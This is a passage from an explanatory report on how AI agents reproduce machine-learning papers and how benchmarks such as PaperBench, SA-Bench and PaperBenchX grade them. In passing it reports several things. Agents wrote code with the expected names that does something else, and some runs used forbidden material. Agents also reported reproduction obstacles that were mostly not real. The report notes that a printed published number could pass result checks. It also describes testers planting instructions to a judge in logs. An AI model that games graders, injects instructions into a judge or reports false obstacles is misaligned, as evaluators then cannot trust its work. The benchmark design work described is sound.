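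Papers also leave out details for lack of space. The best early evidence comes from *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019). Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code, and counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims. Raff reproduced 162 of the papers (63.5%), then looked for features that distinguished the successes from the failures.

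Readability was the feature most strongly associated with whether Raff could reproduce a paper. He measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he could implement it, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. The least readable papers, which needed six or more, were three to six pages shorter on average than the others, and Raff suspects that details of the method were cut to fit page limits. Appendices didn't seem to make up for this, since papers that had one were no more readable. Papers that gave their hyperparameters were more likely to be reproducible, and papers with more equations per page were less likely to be.

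Raff didn't record why each attempt failed, but he recalled four main reasons: unclear notation, missing steps, equations without worked-out derivatives, and missing hyperparameters or other small details. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false.

Authors can often supply what is missing. Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. The replies may not explain the whole difference, because authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff mentions that a reply could have made him try harder. All the figures depend on one person's skills and interests, and many of the papers described well-known algorithms for which he could find lecture notes. Another programmer would probably not have the same overall reproduction rate, 63.5%, on a random set of papers.

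Authors also omit choices they didn't notice making. When a researcher calls a library function, the library's defaults become part of the experiment. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined packages whose objective departed from PPO's published one. People who trained models with those packages may well have believed they were using the published objective, in which case they couldn't have reported the difference.

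Reporting rules can't catch every omission. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on making research easier to verify, the NeurIPS conference introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, which authors complete when they submit a paper. A checklist can remind authors to state the learning rate, but it won't prompt them about a default they have never thought about unless somebody has already listed it. The conference also invited independent teams to reproduce its papers, but the effort covered only 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers.

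Releasing code preserves the choices that authors made without noticing, but it doesn't necessarily improve the paper itself. Raff found no significant relationship between whether authors released their code and whether he could reproduce their work from the text.

### Whether language models notice the gaps

An agent that notices a gap in a paper can look for the missing detail or report that it had to guess. If it doesn't notice, it will fill the gap anyway, because the program has to do something. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models notice such gaps.

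The benchmark by Ma and colleagues has 660 descriptions of research methods, each with one known defect. In 163 of them, the defect is real and comes from a reproducibility report or a user's GitHub question about a paper's code, and the source also contains the answer. For the other 497, Ma and colleagues took a complete description and removed or altered one important detail. They gave the models three tasks: decide whether a description is ready to implement, identify its defect, and, after being told the defect, ask for the information that would resolve it.

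The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was unreliable at the first task. On the real cases, it accepted 31% of the defective descriptions and rejected 34% of the complete ones. For example, it accepted a defective description of a graph attention network, which processes data about linked items. The description says to calculate a score for each link and then convert the scores into weights that add up to one. It omits a step in between that multiplies negative scores by 0.2, so that −5 becomes −1. Without this step, the program would run normally but give some links too little weight.

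Identifying the defect was harder still. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.6% on the real cases when it also had to assign the defect to the right categories. Human researchers scored 52.0% by the same measure on a sample of 50 real cases, so the task is difficult for people too. Much of the model's trouble came from the categories. It found 40.5% of the defects when Ma and colleagues asked only for a description, compared with 16.0% when it had to give categories as well.

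GPT-5.6 Sol requested the right information in 80.6% of the real cases when it was told what was missing, compared with 13.6% when it had to find the defect itself.

In 20 of the cases with an artificial defect, Ma and colleagues also had the model expand the incomplete description into a full specification and then write the program. Of these programs, 70% ran, but only 30% implemented the missing detail as the original researchers had intended. When Ma and colleagues supplied the detail, 95% ran and 90% implemented it as intended. The sample is small, but the difference in faithfulness is large, and running the code would not have revealed it.

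The test may be a little harsh. Each description has one official defect, and a model gets no credit for pointing out a different problem, even if that problem is genuine. GPT-5.6 Sol named a different problem in two-thirds of the real cases. But annotators who checked the official defects agreed that 94.5% were valid and were the main, unique obstacle, so the model probably did miss the main problem in most of these cases. Models newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

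The models in these tasks could only read, but an agent with tools can also run the alternatives and see which choices change the result. Wang and colleagues' agents finally recognised that the parallax correction mattered by doing this, which took 12 runs of an analysis that uses existing data. For the constructed sentence about AdamW, the same approach could take 64 complete training runs, and it would work only if the agent had already noticed all six choices.

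## How is a reproduction graded when there is no test suite?

Matching the published numbers doesn't prove that an agent used the paper's method, so a grader has to check more than the numbers. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote a rubric for each paper with help from one of its authors. A judge model then checks each submission against the rubric, one requirement at a time.

Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning had selected for talks or special notice. Each paper had to include a substantial experiment that fits on one machine and needs no closed model or new human data. They also rejected papers that gave too little detail to reproduce, then contacted 42 authors, of whom 20 agreed to help. The chosen papers are probably easier to reproduce than most, because each passed a check for detail and had an author willing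 to answer questions.

Besides the paper and its addendum, the agent gets written instructions. It may ignore experiments that appear only in an appendix, and its results must follow the paper's general trends within a reasonable margin but don't need to match exact figures. It can browse the internet, except for a blacklist for each paper that covers the authors' code and any other reproductions online. A program searches the agent's logs for blacklisted addresses, and a person reviews any matches. Of 646 runs, 10 had used forbidden material and scored zero. A log search can't detect whether a model memorized the authors' code during training. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought such memorization was unlikely but could become a problem with later models.

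The agent's script, reproduce.sh, has to install whatever the code needs, run the experiments and write out the results. Starace and colleagues ran each script on a new virtual machine with one graphics processor and allowed it 12 hours. The scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most attempted little of the training described in the papers.

### Three kinds of requirement

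The requirement at the top of each rubric's tree is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions, and the levels below divide this into smaller and smaller parts. The division stops when an expert who knows the paper could check a requirement in under 15 minutes. These final requirements are called leaves, and the 20 rubrics have 8,316 of them. (The 8,921 requirements that Liu and colleagues classified also cover three papers that PaperBench keeps for development.)

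The agent's instructions explain the three types of leaf with a toy paper in which a short program counts three "r"s in "strawberry". A grader would check that the submitted program counts letters correctly, that reproduce.sh ran it, and that the output file contains a 3. The real leaves in the table appear to come from a paper on forecasting which examples a language model will forget when its developers refine it.

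| Type of leaf | Number | Example | What the judge model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 3,674 | Code collects one model's answers to a set of test questions, marks them by exact match and builds two datasets from them | Documentation, source code and script |
| Execution | 4,076 | The script has run a simplified version of the forecasting method in every setup in the paper's table and recorded its scores | The same, plus the log of the clean replay |
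| Result match | 566 | The scores show that removing one term from the method makes its forecasts worse on average in all setups | Documentation, script, log and output files |

Only 7% of the leaves check results. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give partial credit. They say a rubric could consist entirely of result leaves, because matching a paper's results is by definition reproducing it, but an agent that did most of the work without matching the results would then score the same as one that did nothing.

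The judge doesn't see the source code when it grades a result leaf. If a program just printed the published number, the clean replay would print it again, and the result leaf might pass. The agent should still lose credit on the code leaves, where the judge reads the program. Starace and colleagues tried to write the rubrics so that wrong work would not pass, but say they cannot rule out loopholes.

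### The scoring rule

The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the requirements directly below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s is the score of each lower requirement and w is its weight. The people who write the rubric set the weights by hand, according to each requirement's importance, not its difficulty. The score at the top of the tree is the submission's score for that paper, and an agent's overall score is the average of its scores across papers.

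Consider a made-up rubric with two branches. The paper's main experiment has weight 2, and a comparison with an older method has weight 1. The main experiment has three leaves: the code is correct (weight 1), the script runs it (weight 1), and the results match (weight 2). The comparison has a single leaf. Suppose an agent's submission passes every leaf except the one that requires the main experiment's results to match.

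- Main experiment: (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5
- Comparison: 1
- Whole paper: (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67

SWE-bench and Zero2Repo fail a task if any test fails. Under that rule, this submission would score zero, the same as an empty folder. Partial credit is more informative about how far the agent got. But the agent didn't reproduce the paper's main result, so the stricter score is better for readers who want to know whether it did.

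The score of 0.67 also doesn't show what went wrong. A second agent that reproduced the main experiment perfectly but never attempted the comparison would also score (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 3, or 0.67. A reader would need the branch scores to see that the first agent missed the paper's main finding while the second confirmed it.

The 8,316 leaves do not count equally toward an agent's overall score, because each paper contributes a twentieth of it however many leaves its rubric has. One paper, about training neural networks to solve physics equations, has 1,963 leaves, and another has 69, so an average leaf in the shorter rubric counts about 28 times as much as one in the longer.

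### How far to trust the judge

Starace and colleagues found that an expert needs tens of hours to grade a single submission, so they built SimpleJudge. For each leaf, it gives a language model the paper, the addendum, the requirement and the relevant files. If the repository is too long to fit, the model first ranks the files and reads at most the top ten. Before giving a verdict, the model must write down what a correct solution would look like and compare the submission with it.

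To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial reproductions of five papers by hand and compared their grades with the judge's, leaf by leaf. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect judge and combines precision (the share of leaves passed by the judge that the humans also passed) and recall (the share of leaves passed by the humans that the judge also passed).

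| Judge model | Cost per submission | F1, all leaves | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its grader because it was nearly as accurate as o1 for less than a tenth of the price. The paper estimates that a human grader would cost about $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

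The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it misgraded about one leaf in six. Averaging hundreds of leaves cancels some of these errors, provided the judge is not consistently too generous or too strict. The judge was best at checking results, which often means finding a number in a file, and worst at grading the code leaves, which are the ones that test whether the code correctly implements what the paper describes. The sample is also small, and Starace and colleagues made some of the test submissions by modifying the papers' original code, which may not resemble what an agent writes.

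Models have improved a lot since o3-mini, but the problem remains. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many newer models as judges of research and coding agents and found substantial noise when the models checked detailed requirements. Taking a majority vote over several judgments helped, though each extra vote helped less than the one before.

Judging errors do more damage when a submission has to pass every requirement. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, uses such a rule and notes that changing the grade on one requirement can reverse the verdict on a whole submission. It therefore had two judge models grade the same 52 submissions four times each, to measure how often the verdicts agreed. In the small constructed rubric, if a judge is right about each leaf 83% of the time and its errors are independent, a flawless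 submission would pass all four leaves only 47% of the time (0.83⁴). Its average score under PaperBench's rule would be 0.83, which is still too low but much closer to the correct score of 1.

Scores from different judge models may not be comparable. Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, has a version of the benchmark by Starace and colleagues that comes with a warning to use the same judge model when comparing agents.

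### Grading the code without running it

PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper version of the benchmark that skips the clean replay and grades only the code leaves. The agent doesn't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per submission. A Code-Dev score would predict the full benchmark score well if writing the right code were most of the work.

It is a poor guide, at least for OpenAI's o1, the one model for which Starace and colleagues report the comparison. The correlation between the two scores was 0.48, where 1 would mean that each score exactly predicts the other. The best-fitting line is:

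full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

By this formula, a code-only score of 40% predicts a full score of 23%, but individual results fall well away from the line. Code-only scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in full scores (r² = 0.23), which is surprisingly low, since the code leaves count towards both. The rest of the full score depends on whether the agent ran its experiments and what they produced, which a judge can't learn by reading the code.

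A "PaperBench score" can also come from a variant of the benchmark. For its GPT-5.2-Codex system card, a safety report from December 2025, OpenAI tested the model on ten of the papers, each needing less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and didn't let it browse the internet. Such a score isn't directly comparable with one from all 20 papers.

### Does the agent work from the paper alone?

The agent has to write the code "from scratch", as Starace and colleagues put it, but it is given the addendum as well as the paper. While writing each rubric, the benchmark's makers asked the paper's author about anything ambiguous and put the answers in the addendum. An ordinary reader would have had to think of these questions and send them to the author. This help could be valuable, because Raff was far more likely to reproduce a paper if its authors answered his questions.

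It's hard to say how valuable the addendum is, because Liu and colleagues counted the gaps in these papers' PDFs, before the addendum fills any of them. Running the same agents with and without the addendum and comparing their scores would test its value directly.

The addendum can't have removed every gap. Some papers also have a second addendum, given only to the judge, with reference information to make its grading more accurate. The leaves can be very specific. One, for a paper on reinforcement learning, requires the program to rescale each reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down. An agent that divided the rewards into 32 groups in some other sensible way would fail this leaf. If neither the paper nor the first addendum gave the formula, the leaf would be what OpenAI's audits of software benchmarks called an overly strict test. The author's review makes this less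 likely, but authors may not notice when a requirement comes from their own code and not from the paper.

Starace and colleagues say that many other rubrics would have been equally valid. They dealt with underspecification by having each paper's authors decide what mattered and how much. So PaperBench tests whether an agent can satisfy one well-informed reading of a paper, with some ambiguities resolved in advance. It leaves more for the agent to work out than SWE-bench Verified does, but less than a paper leaves for a researcher who can't reach its author.

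### Cheaper rubrics

Each rubric and its addendum took many tens of hours to write. In 2025, Starace and colleagues found that the best language models could not reliably write a rubric from start to finish. This limits how many papers a benchmark can cover. Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid this work in different ways.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to write the rubrics. Each of their 310 tasks, drawn from 100 papers, gives an agent an hour to recreate one figure that has been removed from the paper. If the experiment would take longer, the agent has to scale it down sensibly. Claude writes a rubric for each task without access to the missing figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claim rather than details such as the range of an axis. The judge, GPT-5.5, is given the figure. It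 spends ten minutes in the agent's workspace, where it can read and rerun the code, and then scores five things: how similar the figures look, whether the claim is supported, whether the experiment is the one in the paper, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it cheated.

Falck and colleagues checked the judge against 117 rankings of submissions, made by 20 people with doctorates or studying for one, and found that its assessments of quality agreed with theirs. But a ranking shows only which submissions are better than others, and all of them could have failed to reproduce the figure. The five scores also count equally, so whether the agent ran the right experiment directly determines only a fifth of the total.

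Salunkhe and colleagues use the same general rubric for every paper in RECLAIM. An auditor, also a language model, receives the paper's central claim, the numbers to match, and a record of everything the agent wrote and ran, then decides how the rubric applies to that paper. An early version of the rubric allowed a verdict of "blocked" for papers that nobody could reproduce because something essential was unavailable. Salunkhe and colleagues reread ten of these verdicts and found that only three of the obstacles were real. They removed the verdict and froze the rubric's wording in July 2026. An agent that reports such an obstacle now gets a low grade, and the auditor adds a note if it judges the obstacle to be real.

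### PaperBenchX

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most demanding of the newer designs. Its 93 tasks each come from a different paper, in fields including antenna design, optics, chemistry, biology and robotics. The agent has to use the field's specialist software, such as a radio-wave simulator. Each task concerns one claim instead of a whole paper, so the rubrics are shorter, with a median of 38 leaves compared with 192 in PaperBench.

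Along with the paper, a PaperBenchX agent receives a public task specification that names the result to reproduce, the conditions to test, and the evidence to submit. One task is about a grating, a stack of six thin layers with slots cut through it, which traps light at certain wavelengths. The agent must simulate the stack in a free program called Meep, first without slots and then with slots of each of four given widths. It must save the raw spectra and the simulator's logs, and repeat the calculation at finer resolution to check that the answer is stable. If it can't identify one of the wavelengths, it must report this and may not fill in the paper's value.

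This makes the goal almost as explicit as in a software benchmark, but the agent still has to decide how to build a valid simulation. Failures should therefore be easier to interpret, because the agent is less likely to have spent its time on the wrong result. The tasks are also known to be possible, because an expert wrote a private solution to each one and ran it twice, the second time in a clean copy of the environment. Two other experts then reviewed the task. Starace and colleagues had no such solutions for PaperBench, and they didn't expect even the original authors' code to earn full marks, since it was often incomplete or had bugs.

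PaperBenchX also has a stricter clean replay. The benchmark deletes all the agent's outputs, restores only the submitted package in a fresh environment, disconnects that environment from the internet and runs the script. It then locks the files the script produced, and only these count as evidence. The agent's written report can point the grader to a file but can't make up for a missing one.

If an agent writes correct code but its script crashes on the first line, PaperBench would still give credit for the code leaves, because the judge grades those by reading the program. PaperBenchX would give almost no credit, because even its requirements about modelling need evidence from the replay. For the grating, one of these requirements checks that the structure the program simulated has all six layers, with slots that go all the way through. In a table of earlier benchmarks, Wu and colleagues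 mark PaperBench as having no scientific verification based on replay. This is a little harsh, since PaperBench reruns every submission, but part of its score doesn't depend on the rerun.

Ordinary programs check whatever they can, such as units, file formats and whether a number is within its tolerance. GPT-5.6 Sol judges the rest, with access to the expert's results. Wu and colleagues tested this grading system on submissions that were good, partly good or deliberately corrupted. They also planted instructions to the judge in reports and logs to check that they didn't change the grade. These tests should catch gross grading errors, but they don't measure how often the judge agrees with a human expert on ordinary submissions, as the F1 score does for PaperBench. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the models they evaluated, so it graded its own work, as o3-mini did in PaperBench.

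The score is again a weighted average, but a leaf can now earn a fraction of its credit. Wu and colleagues also count a task as fully reproduced only if its score is above 90%. The submission that scored 0.67 on the constructed rubric would earn partial credit but wouldn't count as a full reproduction. The best agent averaged 59% but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks.

A threshold of 90% is a compromise between averaging the leaves and requiring every leaf to pass. If a task has 38 equally weighted leaves and the judge is right about each with 95% probability, with independent errors, a flawless submission would pass every leaf only 14% of the time but score above 90% about 88% of the time. But a submission with a real failure can also clear the threshold, as long as the failed leaves have less than a tenth of the total weight. If the leaf for the paper's central claim had a weight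 of 8%, an agent could fail that leaf, pass everything else and still count as having fully reproduced the result.

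## Why can code run and still implement a different method?

A clean replay can show that a program runs and that it produced the submitted results, but not that it implements the method in the paper. A computer stops a program that breaks the rules of the programming language or attempts something impossible, such as adding two tables of incompatible sizes. It cannot check the program against the paper, so code with a wrong formula can still run without an error. A semantic error is a fault in which the code runs but implements a different method from the one described.

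*SCICOQA*, a collection of mismatches between papers and code by Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), includes a small example. The paper uses a technique called FiLM to adjust a neural network's internal values. The network multiplies each value by one number, σ, and adds another, μ, after calculating both from a separate input. The code first passes σ and μ through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Suppose the internal value is 2, σ is 3 and μ is −1:

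- Following the paper: 3 × 2 − 1 = 5
- Following the code: 0.95 × 2 + 0.27 = 2.17

Both answers are ordinary numbers, so the code doesn't crash. But its network can never multiply a value by more than 1 or subtract from it, however long it trains.

Agents can make much larger substitutions. In *SA-Bench*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 implement SAM 2, a model that tracks objects through a video. SAM 2 uses cross-attention to let each position in the current frame retrieve information stored from six earlier frames. The agent instead joined the earlier frames to the current one and applied self-attention, a more common operation in which every position retrieves information from all the others. It also replaced SAM 2's image encoder with a better-known one. Hu and colleagues found that agents tend to fall back on familiar designs.

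A semantic error can also be a single wrong number. In another of their examples, a reinforcement learning paper uses a discount factor of 0.97, but the agent's code uses 0.99. This factor determines how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% of its value with a factor of 0.97 and about 37% with 0.99.

### Testing a method from a paper

Tests can catch semantic errors if somebody already knows the right output. ResearchCodeBench (2025) gives a model a machine-learning paper and most of its code, then uses tests to check the missing pieces the model fills in. This task falls between software development and paper reproduction, because the model has to understand the paper but the surrounding code determines how each piece must fit in.

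Kong and colleagues report that the best model completed 37.3% of the 212 pieces correctly, and that 58.6% of errors were semantic, meaning the code ran but did the wrong thing. If that share also holds for the best model's errors, about 37% of its pieces had semantic errors, roughly as many as it got right.

Making such tests takes a lot of work. For *SciReplicate-Bench*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) spent about 12 hours on each of 36 papers about language processing. They rearranged each paper's code so that every algorithm had its own function, described the function's inputs and outputs, removed all randomness and prepared ten test cases. A model then had to write the function using the paper and the rest of the repository. The function passed only if its outputs matched those of the original code in every case.

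The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 39% of the 100 tasks. On average across all models, 23.5% of the functions passed and 24.9% had syntax errors, so about half ran but gave at least one wrong answer.

Tests can therefore check a paper's method, but only after someone has turned the paper into a specification. In those 12 hours, Xiang and colleagues decided where the algorithm starts and ends, what inputs it takes and what it should return. An agent reproducing a paper from scratch has to make these decisions itself.

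The tests also depend on details in the authors' code that the paper omits or contradicts. When Xiang and colleagues listed these details and gave them to three models, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate rose from 22% to 47%, eliminating about a third of its failures. GPT-4o mini and o3-mini gained only four or five percentage points, which suggests that missing information was not their main problem. Some of the remaining failures may not be semantic errors, because two valid ways of calculating the same loss can give slightly different outputs, and the tests accept only outputs that match those from the authors' code.

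These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models write scientific code much better. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code in 87.1% of attempts at 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a way of simulating physical objects by dividing them into small pieces. These tasks don't involve reproducing papers, so the result isn't directly comparable to ResearchCodeBench scores, but a current model would probably score much higher than 37.3% on that benchmark.

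An agent that has only a paper needs to write its own tests, and the models were less dependable at this. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* counted a test as successful if it accepted a correct program and rejected every one of a set of faulty programs. GPT-6 Astra's tests succeeded 82.6% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best code, but its tests succeeded only 49.9% of the time. Testing against a paper is probably harder still, because an agent that misreads a formula is likely to repeat the mistake in its test.

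### Checking a paper claim by claim

SA-Bench checks a reproduction against the text of the paper, without using the authors' code or any tests. Hu and colleagues split 30 machine-learning papers from 2025 into 1,491 claims, each describing one decision that a reader can look for in the code. Language models extracted the claims, and human reviewers spent one to two hours per paper checking them and rejected about 17%. For one paper, the reviewers deleted half of the 12 claims they checked, mostly because the models had wrongly labeled an earlier paper's method as a new contribution.

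Hu and colleagues call departures from the paper "semantic drift" and sort them into four kinds. The examples in this table come from agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Kind of drift | Claims | Paper | Agent's code | Average score | Fully faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 523 | Trains on 900,000 game levels | Trains on 10,000 | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Method | 503 | Looks up earlier frames by cross-attention | Uses self-attention | 0.24 | 5.4% |
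| Experimental protocol | 300 | Tests on nine video datasets | Has a script for one and an outline for another | 0.16 | 0.7% |
| Order of steps | 165 | Raises the learning rate, then lowers it | Keeps it constant | 0.19 | 0.9% |

The judge model, GPT-5.5, gives each claim a score of 1 if the code is faithful, 0.75 if it has a minor deviation, 0.5 if it lacks an important part, 0.25 if it replaces the central mechanism, and 0 if it is absent or contradicts the paper. A reproduction's overall score is the average across its claims.

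Four models in three scaffolds averaged 0.221, and the best combination scored 0.301. Claims were judged fully faithful only about one time in twenty. The agents did better on numbers than on experimental protocols, probably because they can copy a number, whereas a protocol may require several datasets, metrics and rival methods.

Some of the low scores come from unfinished code rather than semantic errors. Among the claims that scored zero, 16.2% had only a placeholder, which a reader would easily notice. Another 40.8% had code that used the expected names but did something else. This is more dangerous, because someone skimming the file would think the agent had implemented the method. These shares are rough, because Hu and colleagues got them by searching the judge's explanations for keywords, and about 30% of the zeros didn't fit any category.

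They also compared scaffolds. BasicAgent is a simple loop with a few tools. OpenHands is a popular scaffold for software development, in which the agent writes code, runs it, reads the errors and revises it. PaperCoder is the planning system from *Paper2Code*.

| Model | BasicAgent | OpenHands | PaperCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.272 | 0.277 | 0.301 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.268 | 0.282 | 0.241 |
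| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.150 | 0.243 | 0.256 |
| GPT-4o | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.197 |

OpenHands helped Gemini considerably but made almost no difference to the other three models. Hu and colleagues conclude that scaffolds designed to make code run do little to improve fidelity to the paper, at least with capable models. Error messages help an agent fix crashes, but using the wrong kind of attention doesn't trigger one. The researchers recommend scaffolds that repeatedly compare the code with the paper. PaperCoder doesn't do this either, because its reviewing step checks only code quality.

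The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. BasicAgent also has a command line, so its agents could run their code too, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback from running code. The time limit of 45 minutes per paper was very short for a whole reproduction, and it wasn't applied evenly, since one PaperCoder run took nearly two hours. In OpenHands, GPT-4o submitted no Python files for some papers. Current models with more time might use feedback from their runs better, for example by noticing that a result looks wrong and rereading the paper.

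### Grading without running the code

Hu and colleagues grade the code without running it because results also depend on random seeds, software versions and computing budgets. An agent might implement a method correctly but lack the computing time to train the model fully. A grader who looked only at the results would conclude that the method was implemented incorrectly, but could avoid this mistake by reading the code. Reading the code can also reveal that an agent substituted a different method that happens to give good results.

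A reader can be wrong about what a program does. A repository might contain the right function but never call it, or have the right setting in one file and overwrite it in another. A judge that looks at only a few passages could give full credit in both cases.

The scoring in SA-Bench may also be too harsh. Before the judge sees a claim, simple rules give a zero to any claim whose keywords a search doesn't find, or finds only in documentation and tests. A faithful implementation that uses unusual names could therefore get a zero. These rules decide 30–40% of the claims, and only about 39% of all scores are zero, so the rules may account for most of the zeros.

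Hu and colleagues checked 200 scores by hand and agreed with about 87% of them. However, they compared each score with the evidence the judge had found, so they might not have noticed code that the search missed.

A grader also cannot tell from reading the code alone how much a deviation matters. SA-Bench's scoring guide gives 0.75 to a learning rate three times the one in the paper because it is of the same order of magnitude. In some experiments this would make little difference, but in others it could stop the model from learning. Someone has to run both versions to find out. Reading the code first and then running the doubtful parts would combine the strengths of the two approaches.

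### When a paper and its code disagree

All of this assumes that the paper describes what its authors did, but sometimes their code does something else. To study such cases, Baumgärtner and Gurevych searched 10,636 questions and complaints that users had posted about research code on GitHub and 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper. Language models picked out possible mismatches and people checked them, which produced 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers. The collection also has 543 artificial discrepancies, which GPT-5 created by making small changes to research code.

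Baumgärtner and Gurevych count a mismatch only if it changes the method in a meaningful way. They leave out ordinary bugs, default settings that a user can change to match the paper, and routine precautions such as adding a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero. The real discrepancies fall into three types:

- **Differences** (55%): the code does something other than what the paper describes, as with the sigmoid.
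- **Paper omissions**: the code contains an important step that the paper doesn't mention.
- **Code omissions**: the paper describes a step that the code lacks.

We can't estimate how common discrepancies are from the collection, because it contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined 20 of the papers more closely, they confirmed 129 discrepancies, or more than six per paper. Each of these papers already had at least one known discrepancy, so the average paper probably has fewer. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best system found 45 valid discrepancies in 20 recent conference papers, a little over two per paper. This is probably a better estimate, although the sample is small and the system may have missed some.

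It is harder to say how serious the discrepancies are, because neither study reran the experiments with both the paper's version and the code's version to see whether the results changed. Some discrepancies may affect the results more than others, as happened with the details that Downes and colleagues varied in their simulation.

Language models miss many discrepancies between papers and code, but most of those they report seem to be real. In *SCICOQA*, the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real cases when given both the paper and the code. In the closer look at 20 papers, 94% of the additional discrepancies reported by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% of those reported by GPT-5 were real. Paper omissions were the hardest to find. A model can look for each step of the paper in the code, but code contains thousands of details that no paper would mention, and the model has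 to decide which of them matter.

*Dude* uses several cooperating agents to search in both directions. Some agents list the paper's claims and look for each one in the code. Others list notable features of the code, look for them in the paper and discard trivial ones. With GPT-5.4 as the backbone model, the system found 74 of the 92 real discrepancies (80.4%), while a single agent using the same model found 54 (58.7%). Its precision, the share of reports that were correct, was also slightly higher (93.7% compared with 91.5%).

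A simpler version of *Dude* that divided the work among agents found 75% of the discrepancies, but about a quarter of its reports were wrong. Liu and colleagues explain that a short claim in a paper can have several valid implementations. An agent may assume one that the paper never specified, then report the authors' code as a discrepancy for using another. *Dude* reduces this problem by having a second agent check what the paper says. Anyone grading a reproduction can make the same mistake by treating one reading of an ambiguous sentence as the only correct one.

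### Should a reproduction follow the text or the code?

The case for following the text is that reviewers assessed the paper and other researchers build on it. *Position* argues that the paper conveys the ideas and the reasons for them, while the code must support the paper faithfully. Code can also contain mistakes that a reader of the paper can't see, such as training a model on its test data. An agent that copied this mistake would probably match the published score and appear to confirm an invalid result.

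On the other hand, a program produced the published numbers, so if its network used a sigmoid, the results are evidence about a network with a sigmoid, even if the paper describes something else. Code is also much less ambiguous than a paper, and it includes details that may barely appear in the paper, such as the extra techniques in PPO implementations.

The code authors release isn't always the code they ran. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that authors may update their code after writing the paper, or run new experiments without revising the text. Sometimes one person writes the paper and another writes the code. According to *Position*, public code may also lack steps that raised the published score, such as combining the predictions of several models.

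Many mismatches between papers and their code reflect disagreement between authors and readers about how much a paper needs to explain, rather than mistakes. In *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied software for analysing biological data and found that the most common cause was detail that each paper's authors had left out because they considered it non-essential.

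A reproduction should follow the paper's text if the goal is to test whether the described method works, but start with the code if the goal is to find out where the published numbers came from.

Benchmarks also have to treat either the paper's text or the authors' code as correct, and the choice affects their scores. SciReplicate-Bench treats the code as correct, so a model that follows the text exactly can fail. SA-Bench treats the text as correct, so an agent would lose credit for a step that contradicted the paper, even if the authors used it. An agent that has only the paper can't know about steps that appear only in the code, so missing them is weak evidence that it lacks skill.

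When the paper and the code differ, an agent that has both can try both versions. It could train the FiLM network with and without the sigmoid and report both results. If the results were about the same, the mismatch would hardly matter. If only the version with the sigmoid reached the published score, the sigmoid would be part of the method, and the paper should have described it.

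## How do software-development agents fare when they are given a paper?

ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems from 2023, write software by giving several language-model agents the roles of people in a software company. Both normally start from a short request, but researchers have since given them research papers instead to see how systems designed for software development perform.

*ChatDev* (2023) divides the work into design, coding and testing phases, and splits each phase into subtasks. Agents with different roles talk through each subtask, proposing solutions and checking them. In the design phase, one agent plays the chief executive and another the chief technology officer, according to *Think-on-Process* (2024). To reduce invented details, an agent can ask its partner for more information before it answers.

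*MetaGPT* (2023) organises its agents' work using standard operating procedures, the fixed routines that companies use. A product-manager agent breaks down the request, an architect designs the system, engineers write the parts and a tester checks them. The agents pass on their work in set formats rather than in free conversation, according to *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026).

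Both systems generate a lot of code from a short description. In *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (2025), MetaGPT's agents are organised in different ways to build a snake game, an expense tracker and a QR code generator, among other things. A language model can fill in the missing details of a snake game from memory, and almost any sensible version will do. A paper is much longer and already contains many of the details, so an agent that fills in details from memory may replace the paper's method with a more familiar one.

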